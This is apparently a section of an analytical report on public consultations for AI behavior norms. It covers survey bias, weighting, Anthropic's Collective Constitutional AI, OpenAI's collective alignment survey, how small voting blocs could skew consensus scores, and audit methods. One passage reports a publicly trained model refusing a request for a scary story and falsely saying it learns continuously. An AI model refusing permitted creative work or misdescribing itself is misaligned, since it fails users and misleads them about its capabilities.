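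To prove the formula, let *R* be 1 for everyone who answers and 0 for everyone else, and let *G* be 1 for people who say or would say yes and 0 for the rest. The sample's average is the population average of *R* × *G* divided by *f*. Subtracting the true average of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by *f*. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing by *f* gives the formula. The only assumption is that people answer truthfully.

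If 250,000 of 255 million American adults volunteer their views on an evenly divided question, and ρ is 0.01, then *f* is about 0.00098 and the middle term is about 32. The error is 0.01 × 32 × 0.5, or 16 percentage points, so the survey shows 66% support instead of 50%. A random sample of *n* people has a typical error of 0.5/√*n*, which equals 16 points when *n* is about ten, so the 250,000 volunteers are about as informative as ten people chosen at random.

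In this example, even a correlation of 0.01 means that about 13 in 10,000 supporters answered, compared with about 7 in 10,000 opponents. In opt-in consultations, one side often answers at twice the rate of the other. A random sample drawn from 255 million people would typically have a correlation of about 0.00006.

Doubling the turnout on both sides would leave the result at 66% and the effective sample at about ten. But the usual margin of error would shrink from 0.2 to 0.14 points, so the sponsor would be more confident in a wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

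*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that the first effective sample size in this section accounts only for the precision lost to unequal weights, while Meng's also accounts for the bias that remains. A sponsor could truthfully report an effective sample size of 200,000 by the first measure when Meng's would be ten.

Meng also extends the formula to weighted surveys. The extended version uses the correlation that remains after weighting and replaces the number of respondents with the first kind of effective sample size. In the earlier example, weighting cut that size from 1,000 to 500, so weighting would reduce the total error only if it also cut the correlation by more than about 29%.

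### Vaccination surveys in 2021

Meng's correlation is usually impossible to calculate, because nobody knows what the people who didn't answer think. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three surveys of American adults.

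| Survey | Responses | Recruitment | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | Texts and emails to a random sample of households | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per wave | Panel drawn from random home addresses | 4.2 points |

In April, the Facebook survey had an effective sample of fewer than ten people by Meng's measure. The CDC's count could be wrong too, but a 5% error in it would still leave the survey's estimate at least 14 points too high.

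Weighting explains only part of the difference. The Facebook survey did not weight on education or race, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. But the Household Pulse weighted on both and was still far off. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender, two of the main traits used to weight the Facebook survey. The reweighted wave overestimated by 2 points, compared with 11 for Facebook in the same period, so recruiting the right people had mattered more than weighting their answers.

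Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues examined three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC's vaccination figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* reports similar errors in Germany, where 24 of 34 surveys significantly overestimated vaccination among people aged 18 to 59.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, accepts that the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination but argues that the survey's purpose was to detect local changes quickly, and that its effective sample for deciding where to send resources is thousands of responses a week. Bradley and colleagues found that the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. The survey ranked the states poorly in March but much better in May, so its value for comparisons seems to have varied.

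No agency counts how many people want a chatbot to refuse medical questions, so a company that collects 250,000 answers from its users has no official figure to check them against. It could still ask the same question of 1,000 people from an address-based panel. If the two results differ by 15 points, the smaller survey is the better guide to public opinion, and the company can use the larger one to find arguments and examples.

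### Weighting on votes and attitudes

Weighting can reduce a campaign's effect if the analyst knows a trait that separates the people it mobilized from everyone else. Election pollsters have the most experience with this, because some people's politics affect whether they answer polls.

Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, studied a 60,000-person survey from the 2024 US election that matched its respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. Among likely voters, the survey nearly always underestimated Donald Trump's share of a state's vote, typically by about 11 points. Its final weights removed much of the error, but they used the actual election result.

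Before an election, pollsters can instead weight on how people voted last time, since official results give the correct shares and most voters stay with the same party. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote* explains that Pew started doing this in June 2025, after its polls again underestimated Trump's support despite adjusting for party. Pew used official records to check which panelists had voted. The *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025) from AAPOR, the main American association of pollsters, agrees that past votes can improve polls but says they are not straightforward to use well.

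A consultation on AI could weight answers by how much people use AI. In Annenberg's June–July poll, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over ten years, compared with 14% of light users and 9% of nonusers (people who had not used it in the past month). If an opt-in survey attracted 70% heavy users, 25% light users and 5% nonusers, and each group answered as Annenberg's did, the raw result would be 24%. Weighting to Annenberg's population shares (about 34%, 45% and 21%) would lower it to 18%, the same as Annenberg's result for all adults. A survey with no nonusers could not make this correction, because it would have no nonusers' answers to count more heavily.

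Weighting depends on people answering the weighting question honestly. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the city's 1,900 responses come from a faction that makes up 10% of adults. Suppose that everyone in the faction belongs to one association, the form asks about membership, and analysts weight members down to 10% of the total. If everyone tells the truth, the result is 10% support, which is correct.

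If 900 of the 1,000 members deny belonging, the other 100 still count for 10% of the total. The 900 who lied are counted with the 900 genuine nonmembers, so half of the group that counts for 90% supports the faction's view. Weighted support is then 10% + 45%, or 55%, slightly worse than the 53% the analysts started with.

Ordinary mistakes can also spoil a correction. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that adjustment methods usually assume accurate answers, although opt-in surveys contain many wrong ones. People misremember or misreport how they voted, and *How Much Measurement Error in Recalled Vote Can Offset Nonresponse Error Reductions* (Nishimura, 2025) uses simulations to study how much misreporting would cancel the benefit of weighting on recalled vote. Fake respondents can be worse, because whoever controls them can choose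 their traits. For example, weighting on party would not have corrected the votes of Westwood's AI respondents, because their mix of parties looked normal.

Records kept by someone else, such as the official voting records Pew uses, are harder to fake than survey answers. If participants agreed, an AI company could measure their chatbot use from account logs instead of asking about it. That would not help with nonusers, or with a campaign whose members use chatbots as much as everyone else.

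### What AI exercises have weighted on

Public input exercises on AI have mostly relied on demographics:

| Exercise | Population it aimed to represent | Traits matched or weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI, June 2023 | American adults | Described only as "demographically representative" |
| Anthropic and Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | American adults, screened for familiarity with AI | Age, gender, income and geography, matched at recruitment |
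| Meta's forum on chatbots, October 2023 | Adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Age, gender and education, with race added in the United States |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | A diverse group in 19 countries | No weighting described |

The first row comes from the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*. Huang and colleagues could not match on race in the second exercise because the survey company's tools did not track it.

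Chang and colleagues' claim that weighting makes the results of Meta's forum generalizable to each country's population is doubtful. Before the discussions in October 2023, 59.5% of the American participants said they had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. That March, a slightly smaller share of all Americans had even heard of ChatGPT. Awareness must have grown in those seven months, but participants were probably still far more likely than the public to have used chatbots, and weighting by age and education can't correct for that.

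The forum's control group is a poor check on this problem. Organizers drew it from the 5,476 people who had said they were interested in taking part, so it also excludes the two-thirds of interviewees who were not interested. A comparison with all 16,344 interviewees would better show whether people interested in the event tended to view AI more favorably.

### Choosing the target population

Organizers have to decide whom the sample should represent before they can calculate weights. Huang and colleagues argue that organizers should define the relevant public explicitly, to avoid mistaking one country's preferences for universal ones. For a chatbot used around the world, the public could be the adults of one country, the chatbot's users, or everyone.

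Meta chose the four countries in its forum, all of which have many Meta users. Before the discussions, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact was 77.6% in Brazil, 65.8% in Spain, 56.4% in Germany and 49.8% in the United States. The average would have been about 72% if Meta had held the forum only in Brazil and Spain, and 53% if it had held it only in Germany and the United States. To raise the average from 53% to 72%, a campaign would need to add about 68 supporters for every 100 participants.

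Surveying AI users instead of all adults can shift a result as much as an organized campaign can. In Annenberg's summer poll, 18% of all adults expected AI's impact to be positive. Among people who had used AI in the past month, the figure was about 20%, so counting each user equally would change little. But a company that sampled conversations instead of people would mostly hear from heavy users, 29% of whom expected a positive impact. To produce the same shift in a 1,320-person survey, a campaign would have to add about 200 positive responses. The gap was narrower in the spring, when 23% of heavy users and 17% of all adults were positive.

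Users know the product best, and they have to live with a rule that makes it refuse their requests. But a norm on imitating living authors also affects authors who never open a chatbot. Counting only users would let the company influence who is included through its prices, its marketing and the countries where it sells.

About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. To represent everyone, organizers could weight the answers to reduce Americans' share to 4%, but weighting couldn't supply opinions from the many countries with no participants. They would also have to choose between counting people equally, which gives India and China over a third of the total, and counting countries equally, which gives Malta as much influence as India.

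A sponsor should announce its target population and the traits it will weight by before collecting answers, then publish the results separately for each major population. If a norm has majority support among users, nonusers and the adults of every country surveyed, that support doesn't depend on which of these populations the sponsor targets. If the majorities disagree, readers should be able to see which one the sponsor followed.

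The sponsor could also stop looking for a single average. OpenAI suggests that future work could define several default behaviors, each reflecting different values. This would suit questions such as how bluntly a chatbot should discuss religion, where a worldwide average might please nobody. But somebody would still have to decide which public each default represents, and a government or a well-organized group might want to make that decision for everyone in a country.

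## Turning public input into rules for a model

After collecting the public's answers, staff have to turn them into behavior norms that a developer can use to train a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of doing this. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used votes they collected in 2023, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. OpenAI used its 2025 survey.

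### Seeding and moderating the statements

In the 2023 exercise, 1,002 Americans whom the organizers had screened for familiarity with AI voted on short statements using a modified version of Polis. After casting 30 votes, participants could add their own statements, and they submitted 1,127.

The organizers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them based on principles Anthropic already used for its Claude models. Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds mattered much, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. But at least nine of the 75 principles in the final text closely follow seeds, and five of those seeds came from Anthropic's list. Participants would probably have proposed some of these ideas anyway, such as the rule against racism, but they seem less likely to have thought of telling a chatbot not to endorse "torture, slavery or cruelty". A sponsor that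 wanted the public to endorse its existing rules could write more seeds like that one.

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submissions on its own, using criteria that it and Anthropic had chosen in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and demands that training could not meet, leaving only 275 statements. Removing duplicates makes it harder for an organized group to flood the vote with 50 wordings of the same demand.

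Some removals were closer to policy decisions. The moderators rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. AI agents can now send emails, so whether they should report illegal activity is now a real question.

### The consensus score and its cut-off

Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups. The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, the product of the groups' estimated rates of agreement. The scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

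To decide how many public statements to keep, the researchers counted the distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and found 95. They then added statements from the highest score down until they also had 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement reaches that score if about 85% of each group agrees with it.

The researchers made the public's document about as long as Anthropic's because they were using an existing training method and thought it more likely to work on a text of similar length. But this meant the length of Anthropic's document determined how many of the public's ideas were included. The researchers could instead have matched the number of principles (Anthropic had 58) or kept every statement and given the popular ones more weight in training.

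A small bloc can use the consensus score to keep out a popular statement. Participants cast about 34 votes each on average, so a typical statement received about 125 votes. Suppose that 100 people in the larger group and 25 in the smaller one vote on whether a chatbot should admit when it is unsure, and that 95 and 23 of them agree. With Polis's usual adjustment of one extra agree vote and two extra votes in total per group, the score is:

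(96/102) × (24/27) = 0.84

Now add five members of an organized bloc who have voted like the smaller group on other statements, so that Polis places them there. All five vote against this one:

(96/102) × (24/32) = 0.71

The statement misses the cut-off, although 118 of the 130 voters (91%) support it. Another statement, supported by 86 of the 100 and 22 of the 25, would score 0.73 and get in with 86% support. If the five had been in the larger group, their votes would have lowered the first statement's score only to 0.80, so a bloc does best by imitating the smaller group.

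Five people are half a percent of the participants. Each would have to vote on nearly all 275 statements, since the average participant voted on only about one in eight. They would also have to get into a recruited sample. In the earlier example of a panel with 100,000 members, an interest group with 500 accounts could expect to get about five people into a survey of 1,000.

The same bloc could not add a rule of its own, because it would need the support of about 85% of both groups. Consensus scores therefore protect much better against unwanted additions than against unwanted deletions, and a group that is happy with how the model already behaves only needs deletions.

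Statements that are hard to disagree with also tend to score highly. One of the 75 principles is to choose the response that is "most acceptable", and another is to choose the one with "the most good qualities". Two seed statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare, failed because the groups disagreed, so the final text does not say which should come first. Huang and colleagues take the generally low level of disagreement as a sign of common ground. That may be true, but people who agree that an AI should be fair may still disagree about what is fair.

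### Merging and rewording

Three people separately merged similar statements, then settled their differences by discussion. Merging sometimes changed the meaning. One participant's statement that AI "should only be used as a tool for good" limited what people could do with AI. The researchers combined it with two others into a principle about the AI contributing to the good of humans, which doesn't mention users.

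Merging duplicates also removed emphasis, because an idea that appears in several principles counts for more during training. The researchers left such repetition in Anthropic's constitution, where the word "harmless" appears six times. They removed it from the public's principles so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing one another's versions. This is also a good defense against organized campaigns. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better, and they are unsure they chose correctly.

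Finally, the researchers reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two responses. "The AI should never control, rule or lead humans or try to do so" became "Choose the response that is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". This turned a ban into a preference, so if both responses are domineering, the instruction still favors the less domineering one. They considered a template that quoted each statement unchanged, but chose the style they knew worked in training.

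### How the public model differed

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. In its method, Constitutional AI, a grader model compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution. Those choices train a preference model, which then rewards the chatbot for similar responses.

Training for the first versions of the model gave harmlessness so much weight that they answered "hey" with an apology. The team fixed this by reducing that weight, based on human evaluations. Participants had no say in this change, though users would notice it more than most of the 75 principles.

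The public and standard models did equally well on tests of knowledge and math. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, including disability, which the public constitution mentions but Anthropic's does not. Raters found the two about equally helpful but gave the standard model 22 more points for harmlessness, a barely statistically significant difference equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. An earlier Anthropic policy memo described the models as equally helpful and harmless.

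A rule can go wrong even when nobody manipulates it. One principle in the public constitution was to choose the "least scary" response. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the standard model wrote one. Another principle favored responses that indicate learning from mistakes. Asked whether it could learn new things, the public model said it was designed to learn continuously, while the standard model correctly said that it did not learn from new experiences. The people who voted for these principles presumably wanted neither result, but they had never seen examples of how a principle would change the model's answers.

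These are selected examples. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution. They also trained both models on the same prompts, which they consider a likely mistake because some public principles had little to do with those prompts.

### What became of the public constitution

The public model was an experiment, and Claude continued to use the constitution that Anthropic had written. The Collective Intelligence Project, or CIP, hoped that developers would build public input processes into their main models. Anthropic did this on a very small scale with Claude 3. The March 2024 model card reported that the company had added a principle on respect for disability rights, drawn from this research.

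No public evidence appears to connect the 2023 votes to the constitution that Anthropic released in January 2026. As Landemore objected, a small internal team wrote that document. It also consists mainly of explanation rather than a list of principles, so readers can't easily compare it with the 75 principles from the public. Some of the public's ideas may have influenced its writers, but an outsider could not tell those ideas from ones the writers already had.

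### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI asked people to judge examples rather than vote on rules. Roughly 1,000 participants each looked at five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI chose the prompts and instructed models to write answers reflecting different views of the ideal response.

A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that people agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

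The 80% figure depends on which four answers people saw. Four answers make six pairs. If everyone, including the model, ranks one terrible answer last, they agree on the three pairs that include it. If they rank the other three answers at random, they will agree on half of the remaining pairs on average, for a total of 75%. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's answers were this lopsided, but a sponsor that wanted a high figure could write them that way. OpenAI also notes that the ranking model's training included data on human preferences. This probably influenced how it read the Model Spec, and may have made the document look closer to public opinion than it is.

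OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, suggested changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the second method, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model then checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. OpenAI did not ask participants whether they agreed with the final proposals.

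An organized group would have found it hard to influence this survey, because it could not choose which prompts its members would see. But only about 17 people on average judged each prompt, according to *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers. If 17 people preferred one answer to another by 10 to 7, two of them changing sides would reverse the result. One version of the automated method examined a single conversation at a time, so a proposal could start from the views of fewer than 20 people.

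### What OpenAI adopted, declined and deferred

OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally and weighed them against its safety policy, planned product changes and risks the survey could not reveal. It distinguished clarifications, which fit the existing principles, from changes of principle, and said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, reproduces the wording of one adopted change and OpenAI's reasons for two refusals. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes the same three decisions:

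| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the politician or party | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined, although many participants favored it | It risked individualized political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, although a large share of participants favored it | It needed more research and safeguards |

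The adopted change clarified an existing rule. OpenAI had already said it intended to allow erotica for adults. Of these three proposals, only the one to allow tailored political content would have required the company to do something it opposed, and OpenAI declined it.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that the adopted changes would appear in the next release of the Model Spec. It had run pilots with around 1,000 people before the February 2025 version, and says the pilots informed some modifications. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of consultation. It does not trace particular clauses to the survey there, so the survey's lasting effect is hard to measure.

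### Reducing many opinions to four criteria

Participants in the same survey also rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt, from −10 to 10, and could add their own. Hitzig and colleagues published two versions of this data in January 2026. The full version keeps about 15,000 criteria, including contradictory ones. The core version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt.

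The core version can omit much of the full version. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes a request for relevant Islamic context. The core version leaves this out but keeps a criterion about gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

The selection method may also give too much weight to one person. Nobody else saw or rated the criteria that participants added. Suppose someone writes a criterion and rates it 10, while 16 people give a prewritten criterion an average of 7. Selecting by average rating would rank the first one higher. The scoring rule for the full version avoids this by multiplying the average by the fourth root of the number of raters, which gives the first criterion 10 points and the second 14. For the core version, the researchers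 adjusted the scores of merged criteria and had people review the results, which may have caught the worst cases.

The researchers tested the criteria on new answers, with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. When two answers scored differently, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is a modest success for rules meant to capture what people want.

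### Are such exercises for show?

Both cases offer some support for the charge that companies consult the public for show. Anthropic trained a model on the public's principles and then released other models. OpenAI announced that it had "adopted changes from the disagreements", but the change reported above did not alter its principles. A company can get favorable publicity this way without giving up any control.

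The charge is unfair to the 2023 exercise, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project presented as an experiment and described in detail, including their mistakes. It is stronger against any company that uses such an exercise as evidence that the public shaped its product. If a consultation produces 20 popular proposals and the company already wanted eight of them, the company can adopt those eight and truthfully say that it accepted 40% of the public's proposals, even though the consultation changed nothing.

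OpenAI gives a serious reason for keeping the final say. Participants compared answers to one prompt at a time, without being asked to consider what would happen if millions of people received answers like the one they preferred. Someone might reasonably like a political message written for people in their own situation and still not want campaigns to send a different one to every voter.

Keeping the final say also protects against capture. If the survey had been binding, any campaign that wanted tailored political messages would have had a strong incentive to influence about 1,000 respondents. Such an attempt is less worthwhile if the company can reject a suspicious result. But the sponsor's own interests can also distort the result, and a veto doesn't prevent that.

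I think companies should keep a veto over rules drawn from public input for now, because recruited samples are small and no defense against organized groups is reliable. But they should have to use it openly.

### Rules of adoption, published data and written reasons

A sponsor can publish its rule for adopting statements before anyone votes. The organizers of the 2023 exercise set their moderation criteria in advance but chose the cut-off after the votes were in. There is no sign that they picked it to favor particular statements, but a sponsor that has seen the scores could. Under a better rule, the sponsor might adopt any statement with at least 85% support overall and 60% in every group, unless it conflicts with a published list of legal and safety limits. The statement about admitting uncertainty would then have passed despite the bloc of five, with 91% support overall and 77% in the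 smaller group.

Publishing a rule also lets an organized group see how many votes it needs. The sponsor can have an outside body hold the exact numbers until voting closes, as lottery organizers can do with quotas. It should also keep a way to respond to clear evidence of fraud, and say in advance who would judge that evidence.

Publishing the data lets other people repeat the calculations with a different cut-off or without a suspicious cluster of voters. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project released their code and the 2023 data before and after processing, and OpenAI released its survey data. Outsiders can use such releases to find errors in counting and merging, but not to see what happened in an internal review. A company could also give an outsider a dated draft of its planned revisions before the consultation opens, to show later whether the public changed anything.

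Of these measures, only written reasons apply to the final decision. OpenAI's reason for declining tailored political content is specific enough for critics to dispute, but its reason for deferring erotica, that more work is needed, could justify waiting forever. A deferral should come with an end date or a condition for ending it. The company should give a reason for every popular proposal it refuses, since otherwise it can explain the easy refusals and leave out the embarrassing ones.

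The sponsor could also show participants the final wording and ask whether it matches what they meant. OpenAI persuaded 685 of its original participants to return for a follow-up, so this is feasible. This check would probably have caught the rule against scary stories.

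## Auditing a finished process

An outside reader usually sees a public input process only after it has finished, as a report with percentages. Checks on individual comments can find fakes, but an interest group can also skew a result by mobilizing real people. An auditor has no correct answer to check the result against, but can compare it with results that the same interference probably didn't reach, and calculate the smallest amount of interference that would have changed it.

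### Who took part

Most reports compare the final group with census figures, but a faction's members can match those figures. The auditor also needs to know what people thought about the subject at each stage, from everyone invited to the volunteers, the people selected and those who stayed to the end. For the people invited, the auditor has to survey a random sample or find a good survey of the public that asked the same question.

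In the two English juries on explaining AI decisions, 64% of jurors were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automated decisions, the same share as in a national survey. But van der Veer and colleagues report that the organizers used this question to choose the jurors, so the match shows only that the selection worked. Comparing the jurors with the public on an opinion not used in the selection would be a better test. The paper also doesn't give the views of all 451 applicants, which would show how much the organizers had to correct for a skewed pool.

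Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill ran a Polis exercise on AI with more than 1,000 Americans. Their sample matched the country on gender, region and income, but they disclosed that it had slightly too many Democrats, which a demographic table alone would not have revealed.

### People who did not deliberate

If support for a rule rises by 12 points among participants and 3 points among a control group that skipped the event, the event accounts for about 9 of the 12 points.

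The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which regulated predictive systems that help make decisions about people, not chatbots. Participants discussed consumer rights, the legal duties of companies that build and use such systems, and AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing. The lab compared 202 participants from across the United States with 273 controls, and 52 participants from Colorado with 67 controls.

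Groups this small can reveal only large effects. On an evenly divided question, the national participants and controls could differ by chance by about nine percentage points after the event, and the Colorado groups by about 18. These margins are wider if people in the same discussion group influence each other, and narrower if the analysis compares each person's answers before and after the event. If a briefing had shifted opinion in Colorado by five points, the shift would probably have gone unnoticed.

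Anyone using the results today also has to check which proposals the participants were judging, because people who supported an old proposal may not support its replacement. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that Colorado's original act required companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems and notify people before using one for an important decision. Colorado has since replaced it with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree.

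Control groups can't show whether an event changed opinions fairly. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page summarizes a controlled study in which participants became more supportive of using AI in decisions after learning about concrete uses. Different examples might have made them less supportive. For its California Considers poll, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used two control groups and showed the video briefing to only one. If support in such a design were 40% in the control group without the video, 52% in the control group with it and 54% among participants, most of the shift would have come from the video, and the auditor should examine it first.

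### A second group on the same question

A sponsor can also put the same question to another group. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018) describes two juries of 17 people in Greater Manchester that considered whether Britain's health service should create linked patient records for research. One voted 17–0 in favor and the other 13–4. If the same 34 people had been divided at random, all four opponents would have ended up in one jury about 10% of the time, so chance could explain the difference. The juries also agreed, by 16–1 and 12–5, that patients should be able to opt out instead of having to opt in.

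The two English AI juries agreed on three of their four scenarios but differed on the use of AI to screen job applicants. Across both juries, 20 of 36 people (56%) preferred a system of middling accuracy that could partly explain its decisions. But 14 of those 20 were among Coventry's 18 jurors, while Manchester's jurors split evenly among three systems. Reporting only the combined figure would have presented one jury's preference as the finding of both.

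Degeling, Leask and colleagues (2023), in *Public values to guide childhood vaccination mandates*, held four juries in different Australian cities. All four supported penalizing parents who don't vaccinate their children, but they disagreed about how:

| Proposal (votes for and against) | Canberra | Launceston | Cairns | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a mandate | 7–6 | 9–0 | 13–1 | 13–0 |
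| Withhold family payments | 2–11 | 9–0 | 6–8 | 11–2 |
| Bar children from early education | 5–8 | 9–0 | 7–7 | 6–7 |
| Allow conscientious objection | 13–0 | 9–0 | 6–8 | 3–10 |

A sponsor that had held only the Launceston jury could have reported unanimous support for withholding payments, while a sponsor that had held only the Canberra jury could have reported strong opposition. Some of the disagreement may be real, since the cities had different vaccination laws and the juries met over 13 months of the pandemic. The agreement on mandates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the recruiters excluded people who said they opposed vaccination.

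These eight juries suggest that parallel groups often agree on a broad principle but may disagree on details. Behavior norms consist largely of details, so a company should be cautious about adopting a norm from a single small group.

If two groups share a fault, their agreement can't reveal it. The two English AI juries had the same witnesses, materials and facilitators, and 32 of the 36 jurors came through the same job website. A second group meant to test the briefing needs a different organizer, different experts and another source of participants. It also needs identical questions, since different wording could explain any gap between the results.

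### How many answers would reverse the result

Reversing a majority by adding answers takes one more than the gap between the two sides, so a vote of 520 to 480 would take 41. Finding that 41 of the 520 were fake would also reverse it, leaving 479 against 480. If people changed sides instead, 21 would be enough. Westwood used this kind of calculation to estimate how few fake answers would have changed the leader in the 2024 election polls.

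The auditor should then ask whether that many bad answers is plausible. If a share *s* supports a proposal, there is no real majority when more than 2*s* − 1 of all respondents are fakes on the winning side. The limit is 4% for a 52% result and 40% for a 70% result. Estimates of AI agents on the better survey panels ran from 1% or less to about 8%, so in the worst case they could account for a 52% majority but not a 70% one. The worst case is unlikely if people submit fake answers only to collect the fee, because those answers won't all take the same side.

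Weighting can make a result much easier to reverse. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* reports a maximum weight of 6.5 in a survey of 500 Colorado adults. If a proposal there had a weighted lead of 260 to 240, two people with that weight could reverse it by changing their answers. In a small jury, one person may be enough to reverse the result. Canberra's jury voted 7–6 for a mandate after a fourteenth juror fell ill.

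A result can be hard to reverse and still be wrong. Overturning the result of the Facebook vaccination survey would have taken a huge number of extra answers, but the result was wrong because of who answered.

### Removing one group at a time

The auditor can also leave out each recruitment source in turn and recalculate the result. If a finding depends on one source, it is evidence only about the people recruited through that source unless other evidence supports a broader conclusion.

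Organizers more often break results down by demographic group. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Overall support for the guidelines was 75% to 81%, and it was at least 70% in every group by age, gender, religion, race, education and party. That is good evidence that the result did not depend on any one demographic group, but this kind of breakdown would not reveal a faction spread evenly across those groups.

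To look for an organized faction behind a result, the auditor can group people by their answers to the other questions and check whether the result reverses when each group is left out in turn. Removing people who share an opinion always reduces support for it, so a reversal matters only if the group makes up a larger share of the sample than of the public. The auditor can check this with a survey of the public that uses the same questions.

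### A worked audit

Suppose a company asks 1,000 adults whether its chatbot should disclose when an advertiser has paid for a product recommendation, and whether it should refuse to write school essays that students plan to submit as their own. Two survey panels supply 400 participants each, and an association of private tutors recruits the other 200. After an online event with briefings and discussion, participants support disclosure by 780 to 220 and refusal by 540 to 460. The company announces that the public wants both.

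An auditor with full access to the records finds the following:

| Test | Advertising rule | Essay rule |
|---|---|---|
| Support in a separate survey of 1,000 randomly chosen adults | 74% | 41% |
| Support among all 2,400 volunteers | 75% | 50% |
| Support among participants before the event | 76% | 52% |
| Support among participants after the event | 78% | 54% |
| Change among participants, minus change among 600 controls | +1 point | +1 point |
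| Support in a second group of 200, drawn by lot and run by another organizer | 76% | 43% |
| Added answers needed to reverse the vote | 561 | 81 |
| Support without the tutors' 200 recruits | 77.5% | 45% |
| Support without 90 people who gave identical answers to 12 other questions | 78% | 49.5% |

Support for the advertising rule stays between 74% and 78% in every test, so the company can fairly say that about three-quarters of the public wants it.

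The essay rule fails the audit because its majority depends on the tutors' recruits. Of those 200 recruits, 180 supported the rule, compared with 360 of the 800 panelists. Removing the recruits lowers support from 54% to 45%, while removing either panel instead raises it to about 60%. The briefing probably isn't the main cause of the skew, since participants were already 11 points more favorable than the public before the event. Comparing participants with the controls could not reveal this skew because both groups came from the same volunteers.

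None of this shows that the tutors cheated, since the company had asked them for participants. Their arguments about essays may also be good. But the company should report the tutors and the panelists separately and withdraw its claim that the public wants the rule.

One failed test is weaker evidence than several. A test that wrongly flags 5% of sound findings would flag at least one in a set of 20 sound findings about 64% of the time. The auditor should therefore write down what counts as failure before seeing the data, and be most suspicious of findings that fail several tests, as in the essay rule.

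### What the sponsor has to publish

These tests need records that only the sponsor and its suppliers have. Several AI exercises have published some of them:

| Record | What it allows | AI exercises that published it |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers invited, volunteering, selected and finishing, with opinions at each stage | Finding where a skew began | Partly: Meta's 2023 forum gave the numbers interviewed and interested |
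| Exact questions, options, briefing and list of speakers | Checking for slant and omissions | The English juries; the 2025 national deliberation published its briefing |
| Results for each control or parallel group | Separating the effect of the event from other causes | Meta's 2023 forum, the English juries |
| Each person's answers, without names | Reversal counts, removal of opinion groups | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (2023), OpenAI (2025) |
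| Each person's recruitment source and weight | Removal of one source at a time | Apparently none |
| Deleted answers and statements, with the rules for deleting them | Checking whether moderators removed a position | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (2023) |
| Popular proposals the sponsor refused, with reasons | Comparing the input with the final norms | Partly: OpenAI (2025) |

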